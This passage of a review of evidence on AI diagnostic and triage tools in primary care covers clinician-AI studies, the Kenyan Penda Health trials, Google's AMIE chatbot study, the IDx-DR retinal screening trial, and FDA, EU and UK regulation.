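|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 560 | 380 | 803 |
| 900 | 720 | 260 | 886 |
| 980 | 784 | 212 | 920 |

The doctor prevents many of the weakest tool's mistakes but gains almost nothing from using it. The doctor does much better with the strongest tool than without it, but reviewing its answers turns 60 right answers per 1,000 into wrong ones. Whether review helps or hinders depends on whether the results are compared with those of the doctor alone or the tool alone.

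These figures probably understate a doctor's value in a real clinic. In most studies the doctor and the tool work from the same text, but a GP can also see that a patient is grey and sweating, which may never be entered into the tool. The few errors that a doctor catches may also be the most dangerous ones. However, automation bias would probably grow as the tool improved, so doctors might catch fewer of its remaining errors than this calculation assumes. One compromise would be to let clinicians freely raise the urgency of a tool's advice but require them to state a reason for lowering it. That would protect against under-triage but lead to more needless referrals.

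Easy cases leave little room for improvement, and most cases in general practice are easier than those in the experiments. In the Spanish study, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was right from 62.3% to 74.6%. Accuracy rose by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases but fell by 8 in the easiest. However, Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how well the unassisted doctors had done, so cases those doctors got right by luck count as easy and make the assistant look harmful. The same flaw inflates the gain on hard cases. The unassisted doctors also had no reference works, and one of the researchers is employed by the company that makes the assistant.

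### Loss of skill

A short experiment can't show how years of using a tool affect the user. If GPs come to rely on a tool to ask when chest pain began, they may ask less often themselves, which matters when the tool is unavailable or wrong. This reliance would also make their review of the tool's advice less useful.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a hospital procedure in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on a 2025 Polish study of 19 endoscopists and 1,443 procedures performed without AI. The endoscopists found such a growth in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. They may have lost the habit of searching carefully, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes, such as different patients.

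A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of AI. They measured how often the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
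|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

While the AI was switched on, it clearly helped only the inexperienced group. After its removal, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. But given the uncertainty, the experienced group's true rate could have fallen to about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the one in the Polish study, so the two studies don't strictly conflict.

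Neither study involved primary care. Spotting growths on a screen is a narrow visual skill that an endoscopist practises many times a day, while a GP's diagnosis depends on questioning, examination and knowing the patient. The GP's skills may fade faster, more slowly or not at all. A practice could find out by having its GPs assess a few cases a month without the tool, starting before installation.

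## The view that use must wait for studies with real patients

On a stricter view, a diagnostic tool should stay out of ordinary care until researchers have tried it on real patients and measured what happened to them. Tests on written cases can't show whether a patient is harmed when a doctor ignores good advice, or whether the patient comes back a week later feeling worse. Even when a clinician acts on good advice, the patient still has to go to the hospital or take the tablets, and the treatment has to work. The patient might also have recovered without treatment.

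Developers accept part of this argument. Google Research agrees that moving medical chatbots from simulations into practice "requires assessment in real-world workflows". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, asks for more. In Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, she calls for larger, independent comparisons with current care before the NHS adopts such tools. She wants these studies to cover safety, inequalities and GPs' workload, and to test whether patients end up healthier.

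A tool could also improve single visits while damaging general practice as a whole. Suppose a triage chatbot sends a tired man to a pharmacist in March, a nurse in April and a GP he has never met in May. Each decision may be reasonable, but nobody has seen him often enough to notice that he is losing weight. In *PRIMARY-AI*, Zeng, Tudor Car and colleagues (2026) propose judging AI tools by their effects on continuity (care from the same people over time), coordination between services, comprehensiveness and person-centred care. The review *Artificial intelligence in primary care* uses a similar list, which also includes how easily patients can get care.

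### A narrow tool with a clear endpoint

Studies with real patients are easiest to run when a tool looks for one disease. In 2021 Yao and colleagues published a US trial of an algorithm that checks ordinary ECGs for signs of a weakly pumping heart. The trial, described in the systematic review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026), involved 358 clinicians and 22,641 patients and lasted about eight months. The algorithm read ECGs that clinicians had ordered as part of routine care. When a result was positive, clinicians in one group received an alert advising them to consider an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), and weekly reminder emails if they did nothing. The other group read their ECGs as usual.

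The clinicians who received alerts diagnosed more patients with weak hearts. They also sent more of the high-risk patients for a scan, but overall scan use did not differ between the groups. The algorithm therefore seems to have directed scans towards the patients most likely to need them.

This trial was practical because a scan can confirm or rule out the condition, and the next step after a positive result is standard. An increase in diagnoses doesn't show that patients lived longer or felt better. Naye and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as high and found no safety information in its reports. A doctor who sees no alert may be wrongly reassured about a patient with a weak heart, and counting new diagnoses doesn't measure how often this happens.

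### Two studies in the same Kenyan clinics

Penda Health's assistant checks everything from fevers to skin rashes, so no single scan or blood test can confirm its advice. Researchers have studied it twice in live care. Korom and colleagues, who included staff of Penda and OpenAI, published the first study in 2025. About half of Penda's clinicians had the assistant, and the study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics. Independent physicians then looked for errors in the written records:

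| Kind of error | Reduction with the assistant | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing investigations | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The clinicians also seem to have learned from the assistant, since the share of their visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% by the end. But when Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance.

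The physicians were judging records, so some of the fall in errors may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The assistant prompts clinicians to write more down. For example, missing vital signs trigger a red alert. A clinician who examined patients exactly as before but recorded more would therefore appear to make fewer errors.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran the second study, a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics, and reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma, who provide much of Kenya's primary care) to work with or without the assistant. Between April and July 2025, these officers saw 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part.

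The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two family physicians, who also didn't know the patient's group, then judged each reported event.

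The main results appear below. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and the range in brackets gives the values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | With the assistant | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
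| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
| Better rating for the diagnosis | | | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Better rating for the treatment plan | | | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

The panel of family physicians rated 2,000 visits. Their ratings confirm that the assistant improved what clinicians recorded, this time in a randomised comparison. The trial did not show that patients did better, and it found no clear difference in antibiotic use for fever, in malaria prescriptions or in malnutrition diagnoses.

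### Why the counts and the adjusted result disagree

More patients had a treatment failure with the assistant than without it. The raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the assistant, but after adjustment they were 23% lower. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in failures, which matches the adjusted result but not the raw counts.

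The likely explanation is that the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. The researchers assigned officers at random, without balancing the numbers with and without the assistant at each clinic. At the busiest clinic, Zimmerman, 1,088 trial patients saw an officer who had the assistant and 401 saw one who didn't. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the raw count would make the assistant look worse than it was.

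An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics together | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but looks worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic where failures are common. Agweyu and colleagues dealt with this problem by adjusting for differences between clinics and between individual officers. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the assistant, which supports the adjusted figure, but less strongly than independent estimates would, because the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another.

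The adjusted result, which was the trial's main analysis, is the better guide. But the adjustment relies on only 196 failures across 16 clinics, and the range of plausible effects includes no effect at all. Given these results, a large increase in ordinary treatment failures is unlikely, and a modest benefit remains possible. A future trial could avoid most of the problem by assigning officers separately within each clinic.

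### Better decisions without measurably healthier patients

The two Kenyan studies suggest why better decisions did not clearly lead to better health. The first study's figures imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits without the assistant. In the trial, only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure, so most such errors did not lead to a failure that anyone detected within two weeks. Many patients probably had infections that clear up even if the clinician records the wrong diagnosis, so removing one error in six would change the outcome for few of them.

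Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which left less to improve. Its clinicians could consult an earlier version of the assistant from February 2024, and about half of them had the newer version during the first study, so some officers in the control group had probably already learned from the assistant. Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other.

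The panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and was neutral about the rest. But officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%.

The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Since it had rated only 82 alerts as neutral or worse, at least 634 of these responses were to alerts that gave sound advice. The physicians who worked on the NOHARM cases also left out good recommendations, so the problem is probably not limited to one study. Some officers may have had good reasons they didn't write down, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test.

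This review covered only the occasions when the assistant raised an alarm, so it can't show how often a green tick appeared beside a dangerous plan. This gap is serious because most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. To find the dangerous plans that the assistant missed, physicians would have to review a random sample of visits in which it found nothing wrong.

Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 27 hospital admissions and six deaths to the assistant. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their summary, but they warn in the discussion that the lack of a difference "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence". The warning is more accurate, because the range for death or hospital admission runs from 70% lower odds to almost double the odds.

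### A chatbot before the appointment

Only clinicians use Penda's assistant, whereas AMIE, a Google chatbot, questions patients directly and suggests possible diagnoses to them. Earlier versions of AMIE had outperformed primary care doctors in text chats with actors. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025 and reported the results in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. A preprint appeared in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October.

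Adults who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. A physician watched each chat live through a shared screen and was to stop it if the patient might harm someone, became very distressed, asked to end it or seemed at risk from AMIE's advice. Afterwards the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The doctor at the appointment received a transcript and summary of the chat. Of the 114 patients who began the chat, 100 finished it, and 98 of those attended their appointment.

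The supervising physicians never stopped a chat. This is somewhat reassuring, but stopping a chat was an extreme measure, and they did intervene in milder ways. The preprint mentions three such occasions, including one when AMIE described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that, in the *Lancet* version, physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. Hits Radio adds that a doctor later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious. How safe AMIE appears depends partly on which of these events one counts.

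Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. Two physicians then compared it with AMIE's list:

| Where the final diagnosis appeared on AMIE's list | Patients, out of 98 |
|---|---|
| First | 55 (56%) |
| Among the first three | 73 (75%) |
| Among the first seven | 88 (90%) |

This is a better test than a vignette, because real patients supplied the facts and nobody knew the answer in advance. Still, the reference standard was not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and many of the doctors had read AMIE's list before making theirs. In 44 cases, a doctor read the transcript and completed a survey, and in more than half of the responses the doctor said it had probably or definitely changed what they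 did. If AMIE's list influenced the final diagnosis, the list and the diagnosis would agree more often whether or not AMIE was right. AMIE scored somewhat higher on the cases without a confirming test, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

A comparison of AMIE's plans with the doctors' has a similar problem. Physicians who did not know who had written each plan rated the two sets about equally for safety and appropriateness, but found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had often seen AMIE's transcript, the patient's records and the patient, while AMIE had only the chat. The results therefore don't show how the two would compare if each worked alone with the same information.

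The study had no control group, so it can't show whether AMIE made anyone's care better or worse. Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), goes beyond what this design can establish. Doctors said in interviews that they built rapport faster, but nobody measured rapport with similar patients who had not used AMIE. Patients and doctors may also have reacted to the novelty of the chatbot or to the attention of a research team.

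A small study without a control group can still show whether a tool works at all in a busy practice, and it can reveal problems that don't appear in written cases. In one such study, five patients could not finish because the system failed. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed, the doctor had not had a chance to read the transcript. Two patients wanted help with something other than their stated reason for booking, one with a pregnancy-related problem and one with their mental health. GPs sometimes have to discover the real complaint, which a vignette normally gives at the start.

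Brodeur and colleagues conclude in *The Lancet* that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". This conclusion is right, because in their study a physician watched every chat and every patient also had an appointment with a clinician.

### What the studies leave out

Naye and colleagues searched for studies, published up to June 2025, that compared AI tools for primary care clinicians with usual care or with simpler software. They found only 11, all from North America and Europe. Four were experiments, and the reviewers rated all four at high risk of bias. The other seven had weaker designs and received worse ratings.

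Tools did best on structured tasks such as screening, where a result leads to an obvious action. Tools that improved clinicians' work seldom improved patients' health. A tool that predicted asthma attacks in children reduced clinicians' workload but did not improve control of the disease. Another led physiotherapists to use more kinds of treatment, but their patients were in just as much pain after 12 weeks.

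Only two of the 11 studies specified in advance which safety outcomes they would track, and neither tested a diagnostic tool. One tested software that adjusts a remote physiotherapy programme, and the other tested a tool for choosing antidepressants in 14 patients. None of the studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, relied on it or overrode it, so when a tool's results were disappointing, readers can't tell whether its advice was poor or clinicians didn't follow it. The Penda trial, which appeared after the search, improves on these studies by reporting both safety outcomes and how clinicians responded to the AI.

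The studies with real patients also tend to exclude the people in greatest danger. Clinic staff had already spoken to AMIE's patients and decided that they didn't need emergency care, and AMIE sent none of them to an emergency department. Penda's trial left out patients who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, and only 136 of the 9,347 patients in its main analysis were over 55. The woman of 60 with chest pain would probably not have been in either study. It is sensible not to test an unproven chatbot on people having heart attacks, but these exclusions mean that a good result in live care can't replace testing on written emergency cases.

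### Choosing an outcome

A trial of an ECG algorithm has an obvious endpoint, but a general assistant may help one patient by preventing an unnecessary antibiotic and another by finding a heart defect. Michigan Public reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The assistant advised her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a defect that may need surgery. If Njeri had missed the defect, the boy's cold might still have cleared up within 14 days, and a trial like Penda's might have counted the visit as a success.

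Every outcome that researchers could choose has a drawback:

| Outcome | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' ratings of the records | Differences show up in a few thousand visits | Fuller notes can look like better care |
| Treatment failure within two weeks | Concerns what happened to the patient | Misses diseases that develop slowly |
| Death or hospital admission | Matters most and is hard to misjudge | Very rare in primary care |
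| New diagnoses of one disease | A test can confirm them | Ignores every other disease |
| Continuity and coordination | Covers effects on the practice as a whole | Change slowly and have many causes |

The rarity of serious events makes them very hard to study. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Agweyu and colleagues considered extending the trial to measure serious events but decided this was not feasible.

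Trials may be able to settle whether a general assistant is safe or useful, though some people conclude they can't, because a trial can measure more than one outcome. For Penda's assistant, researchers could rate decisions, track treatment failure, and check every patient's record for a short list of dangerous mistakes. They could also follow a smaller group for a year to catch cases like the baby's. Before starting, they could state how much extra harm would be unacceptable, which the Penda trial did not do.

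The measures Zeng and colleagues propose would be useful additions, especially for triage tools that decide whom a patient sees. A practice could record how often patients see the same clinician before and after it introduces a tool. These measures shouldn't outweigh direct evidence of harm, since a tool that missed heart attacks would be dangerous even if every patient kept seeing a familiar GP.

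### Waiting while models change

By the time a trial appears in a journal, the model it tested is usually out of date. Penda's trial used GPT-4o and was published in the summer of 2026, when much stronger models were available. During the AMIE study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because the system had become too slow, and the published results combine both models.

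Trials can be faster than this suggests. Penda's clinics enrolled all the trial's patients in twelve weeks and followed each one for two weeks. The journal received the paper five months after enrolment ended and accepted it almost six months after that. Most of the delay came after follow-up ended, and researchers could shorten it by releasing the main results as soon as they had checked them.

Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a "temporal benchmark" for one version of the model, and they expect newer versions to do better. The rate of unsafe advice therefore needs measuring again for each new version. Results about how clinicians use alerts are likely to remain useful after the model has changed, because officers often passed over sound advice from GPT-4o and might do the same with better advice from a newer model.

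A stronger objection is that patients might miss out on a benefit during the wait. Taken at face value, the Penda trial's adjusted result means five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. If this applied to all of Penda's 1,000 daily visits, switching the assistant off until a larger trial finished would lead to about five extra failures a day. If the true effect were at the harmful end of the range, switching it off would prevent about one a day. The model cost four cents per patient, so insisting on a statistically significant benefit could do more harm than good.

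This is a good argument for letting Penda keep its assistant, because a clinician makes every decision and researchers have already tested the assistant on thousands of patients. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that advises patients without supervision, because neither the Penda trial nor the Boston study estimated the benefits and harms of such a chatbot, so nobody can do the same calculation. In addition, most of the treatment failures in the trial were neither deaths nor hospital admissions, and a tool could slightly reduce such failures while still making rare fatal errors.

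Health services can sometimes collect the missing evidence without delaying a tool's introduction. NHS England, for example, plans to introduce its triage tool in stages. If it chose at random which practices went first, researchers could compare patients at those practices with patients at practices still waiting. They could use hospital and death records to look for missed emergencies, and practice records to see whether patients still saw the same GP. The comparison would include many more patients than either Penda study.

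## The view that limited use can begin under regulation and monitoring

A trial measures how a tool performs in the clinics that take part, with their patients, their staff and one version of the software. Both Penda studies, for example, took place in a single company's clinics in Nairobi. Hundreds of other practices may adopt a tool after its release, and no study before release can cover them all. Supporters of this view therefore want testing to continue after release. A regulator would authorise the tool for a narrow use, the maker would monitor the results, and the regulator would then widen or withdraw the authorisation.

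The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, accepts part of this reasoning. Medical Device Network (2025) reports that makers of many AI devices on the US market have evaluated them mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks. The FDA considers these tests a useful baseline but notes that they were not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing, real-world conditions.

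The case for early release is strongest for narrow uses, because a tool that answers one question about one kind of patient can go wrong in only a few ways. The best example is a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease.

### The retinal screening trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and treatment works best when it starts early. Fewer than half of people with diabetes in the US have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR, made by the company IDx, lets primary care clinics check for the disease themselves. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software reports, without a clinician looking at them, whether the patient has more than mild disease and so needs to see an eye specialist.

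Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx's software on 900 people at ten US primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers decided each case by majority vote without seeing the software's result. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

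The researchers agreed their targets with the FDA in advance. The paper's summary compares the results with targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but to pass the formal statistical test, the data only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The software found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, for an estimated sensitivity of 87.2% (plausible range 81.8–91.2%). Specificity was 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) after correcting for the extra high-risk patients the researchers recruited partway through. The trial therefore passed its formal test easily, but the data are also consistent with a true sensitivity of 83%, which is below the 85% target.

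The software caught 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight, so most of the 25 patients it missed had less advanced disease. Ophthalmologists might well have missed more. In three earlier studies that used the same grading scale, they found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases when they looked into the eye with a lens and a light.

Some photographs were too poor to read. The software checked their quality within seconds, and the operator could try three times. If that failed, the operator widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times. After all this, 33 of the 852 patients with a reference result (4%) still had no readable images, and ten of those 33 had the disease. The main analysis left them out, but a clinic has to do something with them, and the choice affects how well screening works:

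| What happens to the 33 unreadable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the count | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Nobody follows them up | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |
| The clinic refers all of them | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

Referring these patients is clearly safer, but it leads to 23 unnecessary specialist visits. Another 40 patients had no reference result. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that even if the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, and the trial would still have passed its formal test.

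The trial also shows why good results on stored images aren't enough, even for a tool that reads images. An almost identical version had missed 3% of diseased patients in a laboratory dataset (97% sensitivity), but the trial version missed 13% in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues think the likely reasons are a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by beginners and a less selected group of patients.

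### What happened after authorisation

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to diagnose without a clinician interpreting the images. Its trial excluded people with lasting blurred vision, floaters or loss of sight, who need a proper eye examination whatever the software's result.

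The tool, now called LumineticsCore, has since spread widely. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics, a hundred times as many as were in the trial. The manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the software's diagnoses, which is unusual and gives the company a financial reason to watch for errors.

The company ran a new study when it wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and covering less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study, which recruited patients at eight primary care sites in 2023, with endpoints registered in advance and FDA advice on the design. Competitors have run similar studies. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues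 (2026) report three prospective studies of a rival system in more than 1,200 patients.

Supporters want the process to work roughly this way, with a narrow authorisation and fresh evidence for each extension. But these are accuracy studies. The 2018 trial did not track whether patients with a positive result reached a specialist or kept their sight, so people who would wait for evidence on patient outcomes could fairly say it stopped too early. A negative result from a narrow tool can also reassure people about diseases it wasn't built to find. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five.

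### Why a general-purpose model is harder to authorise

IDx-DR takes one kind of input and gives one of three outputs: disease detected, disease not detected, or images unreadable. Experts can establish the right answer for each patient, and the software stayed the same throughout the trial. An LLM accepts any question in any wording and may give different answers to the same question. A company that builds a triage app on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. Users can also take the app beyond its intended use by typing a different question.

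By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. A month earlier the agency had published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to ask for advice, without setting policy. The agency acknowledges in the paper that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, so it is considering a "competency-based" assessment, modelled loosely on doctors' exams and supervised practice.

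*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises device makers, describes a two-step evaluation. The maker would first run benchmarks on the finished product, covering ten topics that include safety and clinical proficiency. It would then confirm the results with one or more of five methods, listed here in increasing order of rigour: stored cases, silent running, standardised patients, review by clinicians and prospective studies. Riskier uses would require more evidence, and some devices would never need a prospective study.

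One weakness of the comparison with doctors is that language models have less predictable gaps. An exam can sample a doctor's knowledge because human abilities tend to be correlated, and a doctor who reliably recognises heart attacks and meningitis is unlikely to be very bad at recognising another common emergency. GPT-6 Astra did well in Cortico's test overall but missed the cancer in almost half of the patients with pancreatic cancer, so a benchmark without that disease would have made the model look safer than it was.

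The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. This question is central to the view, and there is no consensus on the answer. *GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, with competing advice.

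### Which tools the FDA regulates now

Many tools never reach the FDA, because US law excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on where the line falls. The full text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), gives four conditions, and software that meets all of them is not a device:

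- It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal such as an ECG, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
- It works from medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct it.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

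Software that gives one answer instead of a list fails the third condition. Since January 2026, however, the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules when only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency made these changes without inviting public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", so makers have to judge for themselves whether their tool qualifies.

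The guidance contains dozens of examples. These come closest to the tools used in primary care:

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Analyses an ECG trace to detect an irregular rhythm | Regulates it as a device |
| Suggests possible diagnoses to a clinician from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Doesn't regulate it, or doesn't enforce the rules, if the clinician can check the reasoning |
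| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking, weight and a blood test | Doesn't enforce the rules |
| Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
| Uses ECG reports and blood results to identify a possible heart attack | Regulates it as a device |
| Gives recommendations to patients | Counts it as a device, though other policies may exempt low-risk ones |

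Urgency explains most of the difference between the third and fourth rows. The FDA reasons that clinicians in a hurry have no time to check a recommendation and are more prone to automation bias. A US version of Penda's assistant might therefore be exempt from regulation when it suggests causes of tiredness but not when it warns a GP that the woman with chest pain may be having a heart attack. That distinction seems sensible, but the exemption assumes that clinicians with enough time check the reasoning, and the studies of doctors working with AI give little evidence that they do.

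General chatbots are also mostly exempt from device regulation. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's remit, even though software that gives patients recommendations meets the definition of a device. Whether a product counts as a device depends on the use its maker offers it for, not on what people ask it.

The maker of a regulated device must give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. For lower-risk devices, this can mean showing that the device is equivalent to one already on the market, while new or riskier kinds must meet a higher standard. The maker of an exempt tool doesn't submit evidence to the FDA, which only recommends that the maker describe in plain language the algorithm, the data it is based on and the results of any validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the tool suits their patients.

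A current pilot called TEMPO goes further than the discussion paper by allowing companies to collect real-world data on digital health devices without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides talking therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. It is too early to judge the pilot, but its results should show whether regulators can learn enough from devices in use to make up for the evidence they lacked beforehand.

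### Planned changes to a model

Until recently, a maker who significantly changed an authorised device normally had to apply again, which discouraged improvements. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative, in which the maker submits a plan stating which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what effect it expects. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new application.

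A retinal screening company could use such a plan to retrain its software on more photographs, with a fixed test that each new version must pass. A company whose product runs on another firm's LLM would find this harder because it can't describe changes that the other firm hasn't announced. The FDA holds the maker of the finished device responsible for evaluating it, and asks in the discussion paper how that maker could detect and respond to updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. The simplest solution would be a contract that keeps an old version available, if the supplier is willing to keep running it.

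### Europe and the United Kingdom

*The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Union requires makers of medical devices to carry out a clinical evaluation before sale and monitor the device afterwards. The EU's Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, which means an independent assessor, called a notified body, must review the maker's evidence. Software whose errors could cause death belongs in the highest class. The EU is stricter than the US in that letting a clinician check a tool's reasoning isn't enough to exempt the tool. In both places, though, a general chatbot isn't regulated as a medical device if its maker gives it no medical purpose.

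For AI in devices that need an outside assessment, the EU's AI Act adds duties on data quality, robustness, traceability and a declared level of accuracy. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. Parchmann and colleagues find that the rules allow many technical measures that vary in effectiveness. Two tools can therefore both comply even if one is much more accurate.

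The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also asks makers for clinical evidence that suits the device's stated purpose. The UK's 2002 regulations placed much stand-alone software in the lowest class, where makers certify their own products, and the MHRA has planned to move many such tools into classes that need outside review. Since June 2025, makers selling in Great Britain have had to follow a monitoring plan and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone dies. The agency also runs the AI Airlock, which began in 2024 and brings makers, regulators and the NHS together to work out what evidence new kinds of AI device need. Taking part doesn't authorise a product. UK device law also excludes software without a medical purpose.

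### Whether performance carries over to other clinics

All of these systems rely on evidence from one group of patients to justify use in another. A difference in disease rates alone can undermine that, because predictive value depends on how common the disease is. Among the retinal trial's ordinary recruits, 19% had more than mild disease, and about 69% of positive results would be correct. In a clinic where only 5% had it, about 33% would be.

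Record systems also differ. One clinic may code a symptom that another leaves in free text, and a tool that reads free text must also handle the local language and abbreviations. Finding out how much these differences matter requires external validation, which means testing the finished tool on patients from a place where its developers collected no data.

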